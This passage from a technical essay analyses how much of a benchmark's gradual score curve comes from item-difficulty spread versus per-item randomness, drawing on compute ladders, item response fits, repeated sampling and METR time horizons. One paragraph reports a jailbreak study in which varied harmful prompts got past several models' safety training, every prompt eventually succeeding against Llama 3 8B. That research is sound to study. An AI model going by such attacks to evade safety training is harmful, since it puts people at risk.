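Each model attempted every task three times, and comparing those runs could distinguish the two explanations. If chance decides when an agent breaks through, its breakthroughs on the same task should come at quite different times across runs. If the tasks differ in difficulty and each has a sharp threshold, the three runs should break through at about the same time, and that time should vary mainly from task to task.

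## Item curves measured across training compute

When performance is plotted against working time, repeated runs of one agent can separate chance from differences in item difficulty. Doing the same for training compute requires a series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute, and a separate curve for each item.

### From a compute ladder to a spread share

A team can measure the spread share of a benchmark in five steps:

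1. Train models by one recipe at evenly spaced levels of compute, from a level where they fail almost every item to one where they solve almost every item. Use several random seeds at each level.
2. Give every model every item, and record either the probability it assigns to the right answer or the share of many sampled attempts that succeed.
3. Pool the seeds and fit a logistic curve to each item. The fit gives the item's threshold and its steepness $k$ per order of magnitude of compute.
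4. Convert the steepness into a width, $4.39/k$, and a variance, $3.29/k^2$.
5. Divide the variance of the thresholds by the sum of that variance and the mean item variance.

The table does this for a hypothetical benchmark of four items.

| Item | Threshold (FLOP) | Steepness $k$ | Width | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{22.0}$ | 4.39 | 1 | 0.17 |
| B | $10^{23.0}$ | 2.20 | 2 | 0.68 |
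| C | $10^{23.5}$ | 4.39 | 1 | 0.17 |
| D | $10^{24.5}$ | 1.46 | 3 | 1.53 |

The thresholds have a variance of 0.81 and the item curves have a mean variance of 0.64, so the spread of thresholds accounts for 0.81/1.45, or 56%, of the total variance. Item D alone accounts for 60% of the item variance.

The seeds matter because chance differences between training runs count toward an item's width. Consider a case where all items are equally hard and a model starts to solve each one suddenly, at a point that varies from run to run. A team that followed a single run would calculate a spread share of 100%, while pooling many runs would give a share of zero.

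The number of attempts determines how precisely the team can locate a threshold. Each attempt at a level where the item's success probability is $p$ contributes information $k^2p(1-p)$ about the threshold. With $n$ attempts per level, levels $\Delta$ orders of magnitude apart, and a ladder that extends well beyond the threshold on both sides, the information adds up to about $nk/\Delta$, so the standard error of the threshold is

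$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{n k}}$$

If an item's curve is two orders of magnitude wide and the compute levels are half an order apart, the estimated threshold has a standard error of 0.07 orders of magnitude with 50 attempts per level, and about 0.5 with one attempt per level. Most of the information comes from models close to the threshold. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same property to choose the questions that give the most information about a given model.

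Errors in the fitted thresholds inflate the measured spread of item difficulty. If every item has the same threshold and a width of 2, one attempt per level produces fitted thresholds with a variance of about 0.23. With an item variance of 0.68, that gives a spread share of 25% when the true share is zero. The team can remove this error by fitting every threshold twice, from two separate sets of seeds, and using the covariance of the two estimates across items in place of the variance. The errors in the two sets are independent, so they cancel on average.

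Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at several points in training. Together these checkpoints span about five orders of magnitude of compute, up to $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The models made many attempts at 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the successes on each problem, which could be used to plot item curves, but they fitted their scaling laws to the benchmark averages. They chose Pythia because they knew of no other public family with enough sizes, enough saved checkpoints and known amounts of training text.

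Their results also show why an item curve should record the success rate per attempt. They scored a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded (here $k$ is a count, not a steepness) and modeled the pass rate as

$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = E_0 + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute and the other symbols are fitted constants. On GSM8K, the exponent $\alpha$ rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. The same models on the same problems thus have a steeper or a shallower benchmark curve depending on how many tries the scoring allows.

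### The first model to solve an item

Recording only the smallest model in the ladder that solves each item, instead of measuring the item's curve, gives credit for a single lucky success and makes equally difficult items appear to differ in difficulty.

Suppose all items in a benchmark are identical, and a model's chance of solving any one of them is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing levels of compute. One model at each level tries each item once. The model at the third level is the first to solve an item if the two smaller models fail and it succeeds, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.5$, or about 32%.

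| Level | True chance of success | Items first solved at this level | Items solved at this level or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% | 69% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% | 91% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% | 99% |

No model solves the remaining 1%. An analyst who read the third column as a list of thresholds would conclude that a tenth of the items are very easy and a tenth very hard. If the levels are one order of magnitude apart, these false thresholds have a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude. The analyst would treat each item as a step at its false threshold and report a spread share of 100%, although every item's true threshold is at the third level.

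The false thresholds are also too low on average. By the third level, where the true chance is 50%, 69% of the items have been solved at least once. Adding models lowers the thresholds further, because each model adds another chance of a lucky success. With nine levels, where the chance rises from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, 85% of the items have been solved at least once by the 50% level. Recording the largest model that fails an item instead makes the thresholds too high.

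Checking all five marks for each item doesn't reveal the mistake. In this example, 57% of the items change from wrong to right once and never change back, as they would if each had a true step. Only the other items, most of which change back at least once, suggest that chance is involved.

A second set of models trained with new seeds distinguishes these cases. If each item were a step with its own threshold, it would first be solved at the same compute level in both sets. With identical gradual items, that level matches for only 24% of the items, and an item solved early in one set is no more likely than any other to be solved early in the second.

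### A fit to 6,612 checkpoints

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong and colleagues fitted item curves to the answers of an existing collection of language models, trained on 25 different mixtures of text at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The collection had 6,612 checkpoints, including copies saved during training. Every checkpoint answered all 37,682 questions of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

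For each checkpoint and question, they recorded a probability and fitted the two-parameter model to it. Their method assumes that this probability follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, centered on the value from the logistic formula. In simulations of the one-parameter model, the method needed only two test takers to recover the difficulties of 100 questions, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64. However, the simulated probabilities followed the logistic formula exactly, apart from noise of only 0.01, so the simulations show how efficient the method is when its assumptions hold but don't test those assumptions.

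Fitted ability was linear in log compute on all ten benchmarks, which makes the spread share the same on both scales. Truong and colleagues fitted the line only to finished models, because the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) changes during training and makes an unfinished model's compute hard to compare. Each line is therefore fitted to at most 14 model sizes.

An earlier draft of the same work followed individual models through training. In the two models and two datasets it plotted, accuracy and the ability fitted to right-or-wrong answers both jumped during training, while the probability the model assigned to the right answer, out of everything it could write, changed smoothly. Truong and colleagues gave this as their reason for fitting probabilities. The final paper reports a similar straight line for right-or-wrong answers too, perhaps because it compares finished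 models of different sizes rather than stages of one training run.

They then tested whether a model's results on easy questions predict its results on hard ones. They split each benchmark into an easy and a hard part, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy part only, and combined that estimate with the fitted parameters of the hard questions to predict the checkpoint's score on them. In the example they plotted, from OpenBookQA, the predicted curve closely followed the measured one. The predictions were also close when they estimated ability on ARC Easy and predicted scores on ARC Challenge. Abilities fitted separately on the two ARC benchmarks had a correlation of 0.99.

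This supports the idea that easy and hard science questions lie on one scale and differ mainly in position. But the hard questions' parameters came from models trained on other text mixtures across the same range of sizes, so the method already had data on how hard questions respond to compute. It can forecast how a new mixture will do on familiar questions, but it can't locate a question's threshold if no model has come near it. The comparison also used average curves, and different sets of item curves can have the same average.

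The method found no predictable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande, another common-sense test. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too similar. The fitted difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

### Spread shares from the fitted difficulties

The spread shares in the table are calculated from the three standard deviations with the earlier formula, $\mathrm{Var}(b)/(\mathrm{Var}(b) + 3.29/a^2)$, for three assumed values of the discrimination $a$. Truong and colleagues do not calculate these shares. The last column gives the discrimination at which difficulty spread and item width would contribute equally.

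| Benchmark | Deviation of difficulty | Share if $a=1$ | Share if $a=2$ | Share if $a=3$ | $a$ for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.19 | 1% | 4% | 9% | 9.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 2% | 9% | 19% | 6.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.55 | 8% | 27% | 45% | 3.3 |

The result for ARC Challenge depends heavily on the typical discrimination. Truong and colleagues show the discrimination values as histograms and report only their standard deviation, which is 0.14 on BoolQ, 0.30 on HellaSwag and 0.61 on ARC Challenge.

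This variation lowers the shares further. If the discriminations on ARC Challenge follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.61, the share falls from 8% to 3% when the mean discrimination is 1, and from 45% to 42% when it is 3.

The typical discrimination may be near 1, but the evidence is weak. Truong and colleagues drew the discriminations in their simulations from a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a spread parameter of 0.5. If that parameter is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the simulated discriminations have a standard deviation of 0.60, almost the same as on ARC Challenge. The spread share would then be about 5%. But Truong and colleagues chose these settings rather than measuring them, and the match could be a coincidence.

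*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and found a median discrimination of 1.49. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an item with a discrimination of about 2.45 as steep.

The value 1.49 doesn't transfer to the formula for ARC Challenge, where it would give a share of 17%, because the unit of ability is a convention, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. The study of proofs sets the standard deviation of ability across its models to 1, and on that scale the steep item still needs 1.8 standard deviations of ability to go from 10% to 90%. A discrimination fitted to 6,612 small checkpoints may use a quite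 different unit.

The product of the discrimination and the standard deviation of difficulty transfers between scales because it is the same in any unit, provided both factors come from the same fit. The spread of difficulty and the gradual rise of each item's curve contribute equally to the width of the benchmark curve when this product is 1.81. On Humanity's Last Exam, with a discrimination of 1.49 for every item, the spread of difficulty would contribute 40% if the difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, and 60% if it were 1.5. The fitted difficulties run from −2.06 to 5.67, but the models answered only 17% of the questions correctly on average, so the difficulties of the hardest questions are extrapolations.

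A typical discrimination also leaves out the items with the shallowest curves. Discriminations on Humanity's Last Exam go down to 0.00, and an item with zero discrimination has a flat curve and an infinite variance. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 and every item has a discrimination of 1.5, the spread of difficulty accounts for 61% of the benchmark curve's variance. If one item in a hundred instead had a discrimination of 0.1, that share would fall to 32%.

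*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) suggests that extreme discrimination estimates can be unreliable. It fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But the 25 most discriminating items of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, kept on average only 28% of their fitted discrimination over ten random splits of the data. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values toward the middle raised this to 68%. The spread share comes out too high when items look steeper than they are, and too low when they look flatter.

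### What the score in the fit measures

The low shares for BoolQ, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge also depend on the score Truong and colleagues chose. They used the probability the model assigns to the text of the right option, normalized by its length in characters to avoid penalizing long answers. This is commonly done by taking the geometric mean probability per character, which gives a score that behaves quite differently from a chance of success.

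If the right option is 20 characters long and the model gives the whole text a probability of one in a million, the score is 0.50, because $0.5^{20}$ is about one in a million. Raising the probability ten-thousandfold, to 1%, raises the score to 0.79. For the score to rise from 0.10 to 0.90, the probability would have to rise from $10^{-20}$ to 12%.

An item's fitted threshold on this scale is the point where the per-character probability passes one half, which is a poor guide to whether the model ranks the right option above the others. The fitted curves are therefore likely to be much wider than curves of the chance of a correct answer, and the share attributed to the spread of item difficulty is likely to be smaller. Scoring only whether the model's preferred answer is correct would instead push that share toward 100%.

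The score might also explain why BoolQ's items look so similar. Every question has the same two possible answers, "yes" and "no", so the text of the right answer varies little between items. Differences in the difficulty of the reading passages would then barely show in the score.

Fitted difficulties can also be uninformative when the models are small. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested ten small model designs on eleven benchmarks at increasing training budgets. Accuracy rose clearly with compute on most benchmarks, but it fell on BoolQ and stayed at chance level on WinoGrande (50.8% at $10^{20}$ FLOP). If models of this size have not begun to solve BoolQ questions, the narrow range of fitted difficulties is weak evidence about how far apart the thresholds are. The questions might differ widely in difficulty for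 larger models.

The fit assumes that every item curve is logistic. Truong and colleagues support this assumption with strong correlations between fitted and measured probabilities, and with plots of one randomly chosen question per benchmark. The correlations pool all questions, so they would be high even if the fit captured only that some answers are always more predictable than others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the shape more directly by adding a guessing level and a ceiling below 100% to the logistic curve. By one standard criterion, the guessing level improved the fit on only one of eight benchmarks, and the ceiling improved it on none. This supports the plain logistic curve for safety tests, where models do not choose from a list of options. Guessing matters more on multiple-choice questions.

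### Images that follow the average

Research on image classifiers has tested item curves without assuming their shape. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers and tracked how often they classified each image correctly as training went on. Each image's profile plots this frequency against the classifiers' average accuracy on the whole test set, which is the benchmark score.

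They sorted the profiles into four types. Even poor classifiers get easy images right, and even the best get hard images wrong. On a compatible image, a classifier's chance of success is close to its average accuracy, so classifiers with 30% average accuracy get it right about 30% of the time. On a non-monotone image, accuracy falls over some range as average accuracy rises. They counted an image as non-monotone if these falls added up to more than 10 percentage points, and assigned each remaining image to whichever of the other three types its profile most resembled.

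For a significant number of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, accuracy improves as gradually as it does on the whole benchmark. Kaplun and colleagues call these images compatible, and point out that one might have expected every profile to be a step, with each image going from never to always recognized at some level of average accuracy.

The profiles are plotted against average accuracy, so their average must be a straight line from 0 to 1. By the variance formula, that line has a variance of 1/12. A perfectly compatible image has this line as its profile, so it has the same variance. If a fraction $c$ of the images were perfectly compatible, and no profile ever fell, the mean item variance would be at least $c/12$, and the spread share would be at most $1-c$. With 40% perfectly compatible images, for example, the share would be at most 60%.

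This limit applies to an axis of average accuracy, not log compute, and the spread share would change if the axis were stretched unevenly. The profiles are also averages over training runs, so a smooth profile doesn't mean that any one classifier learned the image gradually. This doesn't affect the spread share.

The logistic model does not fit the non-monotone images. One photograph, labeled "Dalmatian", shows a Dalmatian and a soccer ball. Only the better classifiers detect the ball, which makes them less likely to choose the correct label. In another example, weak classifiers label a picture of corn cobs as a honeycomb, while somewhat better ones assign honeycomb a low probability but do not yet assign corn a high one.

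Kaplun and colleagues built a test from 1,000 such images, all correctly labeled, on which ordinary classifiers get worse as they improve elsewhere. When accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these images fell by about 20 points. Kaplun and colleagues also prove that a simple theory with one skill level per classifier and one difficulty per image cannot produce this behavior. The two-parameter model cannot produce it either when discrimination is positive, because its curves then only rise.

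Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet before learning CIFAR-10 had almost no non-monotone images, and the great majority of images became compatible. Two network designs had similar profiles when both were pretrained or neither was. The shape of an item curve thus depends on how the models were trained as well as on the item, so a spread share measured with one training recipe may not hold for another.

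Meding and colleagues (2022) found, across many image classifiers, large groups of images that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. This can be consistent with gradual profiles, because a collection of finished classifiers covers a narrow range at the top of the training curve, whereas a profile covers the whole curve. For example, if an item has a width of two orders of magnitude of compute and a threshold two orders below the models in the collection, those models solve it 99% of the time even though its curve is gradual. An abundance of such items shows that thresholds are spread widely compared with the range of the models tested, not that any single curve is steep.

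### Item records for larger language models

The models in *Item Response Scaling Laws* have at most 1 billion parameters, but item-level results exist for much larger models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) published the answers of 65 models to each of 109,564 items from 27 benchmarks. These models range from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 2,211 models on six groups of benchmarks, the largest with 12,032 items.

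The models in both collections differ in recipe as well as compute. The 65 models come from 26 organizations. In a set of 140 models that Qu and colleagues tested on 500 competition math problems, larger models tended to have higher ability, but so did newer models of similar size. Differences between recipes make item curves look wider when plotted against compute. If every item has a width of one order of magnitude within any one recipe, and the thresholds have a standard deviation of one order, the spread share is 85%. If recipes also differ in efficiency by a standard deviation of half an order, the item curves pooled over all recipes have more than twice the variance, and the share falls to 70%.

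Fitting ability instead of compute avoids this, as long as one number is enough to describe each model's ability. Krumdick and colleagues found that fitting several abilities per model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than fitting one. The average error was below 7 percentage points with only 16 answers from a new model. If models have different strengths, a fit with a single ability treats some of those differences as randomness in the items, which flattens the curves and lowers the spread share.

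The difficulties fitted by Qu and colleagues do seem meaningful. On the 500 math problems, typical fitted difficulty rose with the level that human annotators had assigned, with a few exceptions such as the easiest level in geometry. But Qu and colleagues prove only that the method recovers the right ranking of items and models, and calculating a spread share also requires the distances between items.

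The records in both collections are also marks of right or wrong, which hide a model's chance of solving an item.

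## What repeated attempts at the same item show

Repeated attempts at the same item give a better estimate of a model's chance of solving it than a single attempt does. If a model solves an item in ten out of ten independently sampled attempts, its training compute is probably well above the item's threshold. Ten failures suggest that it is well below, and a mixed result suggests that it is in the range where the chance of success is rising. Mixed results should be rare on a benchmark whose items have steep curves and widely scattered thresholds, and common on one whose items have gradual curves and similar thresholds. Repeated attempts by a single model can therefore give evidence about how much of the benchmark curve's gradualness comes from the spread of item difficulty, without a series of models trained with different amounts of compute.

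### Agreement between two attempts

Take a benchmark whose item curves and thresholds are both normal, and a model that scores 50% on it. Each attempt at item $j$ works like a draw of the random quantity $T_j$, and the attempt succeeds if the draw falls below the model's position on the log-compute axis. Two attempts at one item share the item's midpoint, while the rest of each draw is separate. Across all items, the correlation between the two draws is

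$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the thresholds and $s$ that of each item curve. This is the spread share. A score of 50% puts the model at the center of the distribution, so two attempts agree when both draws fall on the same side of the center. The fraction of items on which this happens is

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula can be derived geometrically. Two normal quantities with correlation $r$ behave like the positions of one random point in the plane, measured along two directions that meet at an angle whose cosine is $r$. The measurements have opposite signs only when the point lies in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. The chance of disagreement is therefore $\arccos(r)/\pi$, and the chance of agreement is $1 - \arccos(r)/\pi$.

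Two attempts always agree when items are step-shaped ($r = 1$) and agree half the time when items are gradual and identical ($r = 0$). The table gives the agreement for the three benchmarks that are four orders of magnitude wide, each with a model that scores 50%.

| Item width | Spread share | Items on which two attempts agree | Items with a success rate of 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 26% |
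| 2 | 75% | 77% | 54% |
| 3 | 44% | 64% | 85% |

The three aggregate curves are identical, but the agreement differs by 25 points between the top row and the bottom row. Solving the formula for $r$ turns a measured agreement into a spread share:

$$r = \sin\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

On a test the size of GPQA Diamond (198 items), an agreement of 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The resulting spread share is 75%, with a standard error of about 6 points.

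A score far from 50% raises the agreement for a trivial reason. If every item is equally hard and a model solves each one 90% of the time, two attempts both succeed on 81% of the items and both fail on 1%, so they agree on 82% of them. For any score $S$ and any set of items, the agreement is

$$A = S^2 + (1-S)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$ is the variance of the success rates across items. Only the last term reflects differences between items. An analyst can still estimate $r$ at other scores by solving the normal model numerically.

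The estimate of the spread share depends heavily on the normal model, because attempts at one level of compute cannot show how an item's success rate changes with compute. Suppose half of the items are steps and the other half are identical gradual items that follow the aggregate curve, as in the proof that any spread share fits the same curve. At a score of 50%, two attempts agree on all the steps and on half of the gradual items, or 75% overall. The formula converts this into a spread share of 71%, but the true share is 50%. Repeating the comparison at several levels of compute would reveal the error, because the steps would switch abruptly from failure to success while the success rates of the gradual items rose slowly.

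### Why one model gives only an upper limit

An item curve averages over both training runs and attempts. Two attempts by one model share the chance outcomes of its training, such as whether it happened to learn a skill the item needs. This makes them agree more often, and the formula counts the extra agreement as difficulty spread. In the normal model, the result from a single model is therefore an upper limit on the spread share.

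Agreement between repeated attempts can overstate how much of a curve's width comes from differences in item difficulty. For example, if the aggregate curve is four orders of magnitude wide, its squared width is 16. Differences in difficulty might account for 7 of the 16, chance during training for 5, and chance during the attempt for 4. Two attempts by one model share the first two components, so they have a correlation of 12/16 and agree on 77% of items. An estimate based on that agreement would attribute 75% of the squared width to difficulty, but the true share is 7/16, or 44%.

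Separately trained models give a better estimate. If a team trains two models with the same recipe and compute but different random seeds, attempts by the two models have only the item in common. In the example, they agree on 64% of items, and the formula gives the correct 44%. The 31-point gap between the two estimates is the contribution of chance during training. Slow improvement with compute needs no separate correction, because it already lowers the agreement. If an item's curve stays near 40% for a long stretch, about 60% of attempts across training runs fail in that stretch.

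This requires one additional training run instead of a ladder of them, although for the largest models even one is expensive. Comparing models from different developers would be cheaper, but their training texts and methods also differ. A model trained on more chemistry will solve different items from one trained on more code, and the formula would attribute those differences to gradual item curves, which could make the estimate too low.

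The upper limit is uninformative when the model always gives its most likely answer, because repeated attempts then agree 100% of the time, whatever the items are like.

### Many attempts at the same math problem

Two attempts per item are enough to estimate an average correlation, but hundreds of attempts show how success rates vary across items, including items a model almost never solves. Researchers have collected such data to study how much a model gains from extra tries when a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

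If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability

$$(1-p_i)^k$$

For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts $k$. A problem with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. But Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly, as a power law $a k^{-b}$. They plotted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.

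Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used Brown's data on Pythia models attempting 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. They confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with repeated attempts. The average failure rate follows a power law because a small fraction of problems have extremely low success rates. The models solve the easier problems within a few attempts, and after that the average failure rate comes almost entirely from problems that a model solves once in thousands of attempts.

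The simplest case with this behavior is a benchmark on which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If a model solves every problem on a benchmark half the time, the chance that it fails all of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is $2^{-k}$. A benchmark whose problems vary in difficulty can have the same score on the first attempt.

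| Attempts | Unsolved, every problem at 50% | Unsolved, rates spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.0% |

The problems still unsolved after 100 attempts on the evenly spread benchmark have an average success rate of about 1%. Because these problems are so hard, going from 10 attempts to 100 cuts the unsolved share only about ninefold, whereas each additional attempt halves it on the other benchmark.

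In the normal model, success rates at a score of 50% are evenly spread when the thresholds and the item curves have the same standard deviation, so the spread share is 50%. Two attempts then agree on two thirds of the items. The arcsine formula and the table both give this result. In the table, 33% of items are failed twice, and by symmetry another 33% are solved twice.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the average failure rate after $k$ attempts falls as $k^{-b}$ when the density of success rates $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. The converse holds under mild conditions. A smaller $b$ means more very hard problems and a slower decline. In the normal model, $b$ tends toward $s^2/\tau^2$, the item variance divided by the threshold variance, as the number of attempts grows. A spread share of 75% gives a limiting exponent of one third, but the exponent approaches this limit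 slowly. Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, the failure rate of a benchmark that starts at 50% drops from about 20% to 3%, which corresponds to an exponent of nearly 0.4.

A second dataset contains an exception to the rule. Researchers tried many variations of 159 harmful prompts on several companies' models to get past their safety training. For most models, the average failure rate of the attacks followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, it fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely resistant prompts to slow the decline.

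The lowest success rates are hard to measure because, in 1,000 attempts, a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries will usually look the same as one it can never solve. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to all the success rates and require it to match the number of problems whose rates are too low to measure. In tests on synthetic data, this method predicted the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted to the averages. It still requires a guess about how success rates are distributed among the unsolved problems, just as calculating a spread share requires a guess about the thresholds of unsolved items.

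The success rates were also very low, and in most of the fitted distributions the highest was only around 1% or 10%. If no problem has a rate above 1%, two attempts agree on at least 98% of the problems because both usually fail. The agreement formula for a score of 50% would be useless on such data, but the variation between success rates can still be measured with enough attempts.

The horizontal axis of these curves is inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. Ten times as many attempts use ten times as much of it. On a logarithmic axis of attempts, the curve of a problem with a low success rate always has the same 10–90 width, 1.34 orders of magnitude, and the success rate only moves the curve left or right. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, differences between problems account for 38% of the variance along this axis. The 38% doesn't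 apply to training compute, where the width of an item's curve depends on how quickly further training raises $p_i$. Truong and colleagues connect the two kinds of compute by calculating each problem's $p_i$ from the model's ability and the problem's difficulty and discrimination, then averaging over problems.

### Success against the length of a task

Much of the testing with repeated attempts is now done on AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. The best-known results come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a task's length as the time it takes a human expert and introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

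To find it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, with the logarithm of human working time on the horizontal axis. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the length at which the agent is likely to succeed four times out of five. These two numbers determine the width of the whole curve. On a logistic curve, moving from 50% to 80% changes the log-odds of success by $\ln 4$, and moving from 10% to 90% changes them by $2\ln 9$, which is 3.17 times as much. With $h_{50}$ and $h_{80}$ for the two horizons,

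$$\text{10–90 width} = 3.17 \times \log_{10}\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}}$$

in orders of magnitude of task length. The table applies this to METR's estimates for three models. The figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are those that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected when GPT-5 came out, and the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's initial ones from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 10–90 width |
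|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 3.6 |

For GPT-5, the fitted success rate falls from 90% on tasks of about 9 minutes to 10% on tasks of about 34 hours. The width for Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026 and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the model's 50% horizon were a fifth shorter and its 80% horizon were unchanged, the width would still be 3.3.

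Such a wide curve could arise in two ways. GPT-5 might have a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task, or always solve half of the two-hour tasks and never the others. The logistic fit is the same in both cases, for the same reason that a benchmark's spread share cannot be determined from its aggregate curve. Here, though, the model stays fixed and the tasks vary, so the split concerns the curve over task length. Chance variation on each task corresponds to item width, and differences between tasks of equal length correspond to difficulty spread.

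METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR currently runs each task six times. With six runs, these figures imply that two randomly chosen runs of the same task have the same outcome 80% to 89% of the time, depending on how the mixed results divide.

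In the normal model, all six attempts at an item have the same outcome for two thirds of the items when $r$ is about 0.89. Differences between tasks of similar length would then account for 89% of the variance of GPT-5's curve, and chance for 11%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for METR's method. With eight attempts instead of six, the share due to differences would be 91%. The range of task lengths, from 90 minutes to three hours, adds less than 1% of the variance by itself, so the comparison is almost entirely between tasks that take humans about the same time.

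By the rule of squared widths, GPT-5's curve would narrow from 2.3 orders of magnitude to about 0.8 if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for it. If difficulty still varied but every run of a task had the same outcome, the curve would narrow only to 2.2. This estimate of the effect of task difficulty depends on METR's rounded thirds. It is also an upper limit because it comes from a single model, and a second GPT-5 trained from scratch might always solve some of the tasks that the first always fails.

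Part of the difference between tasks of equal length probably comes from errors in the lengths. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times in which its human contractors completed a task, and for some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate. A task that takes one hour but is estimated at three will look surprisingly easy for its length. Such errors flatten the curve over task length, and repeated runs cannot remove their effect because every run uses the same wrong length.

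Human time may also be a distorted scale for AI difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item response theory. It replaced METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the flat stretch, so the distance between its two horizons covers a smaller range of difficulty than the width of 2.3 suggests. The fitted 90% point at 9 minutes is especially doubtful.

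### Curves on a narrower set of problems

If much of a curve's width comes from differences between tasks of equal length, tasks of one kind should produce a steeper curve. Holmes and Schmitt (2026) offer a comparison in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, which analyzes 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that people solve with the help of programming. They measured a problem's length as the geometric mean of its five fastest human solving times.

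The three strongest models tested had 50% horizons of 2.57, 3.38 and 4.28 hours, and 80% horizons between 1 and 1.35 hours. Whichever 80% horizon each model had, its curve must be between 0.9 and 2.0 orders of magnitude wide. That is narrower than any of the three widths from METR's software tasks, which come from several sources and cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. This fits the explanation that variety among tasks flattens the curve, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, including how human time was measured. Only three or four problems were longer than each model's 50% horizon, and the 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

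Holmes and Schmitt also test a theory in which chance alone does the work. If an agent has a constant risk of making an irrecoverable mistake for each unit of work, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = e^{-\lambda t}$$

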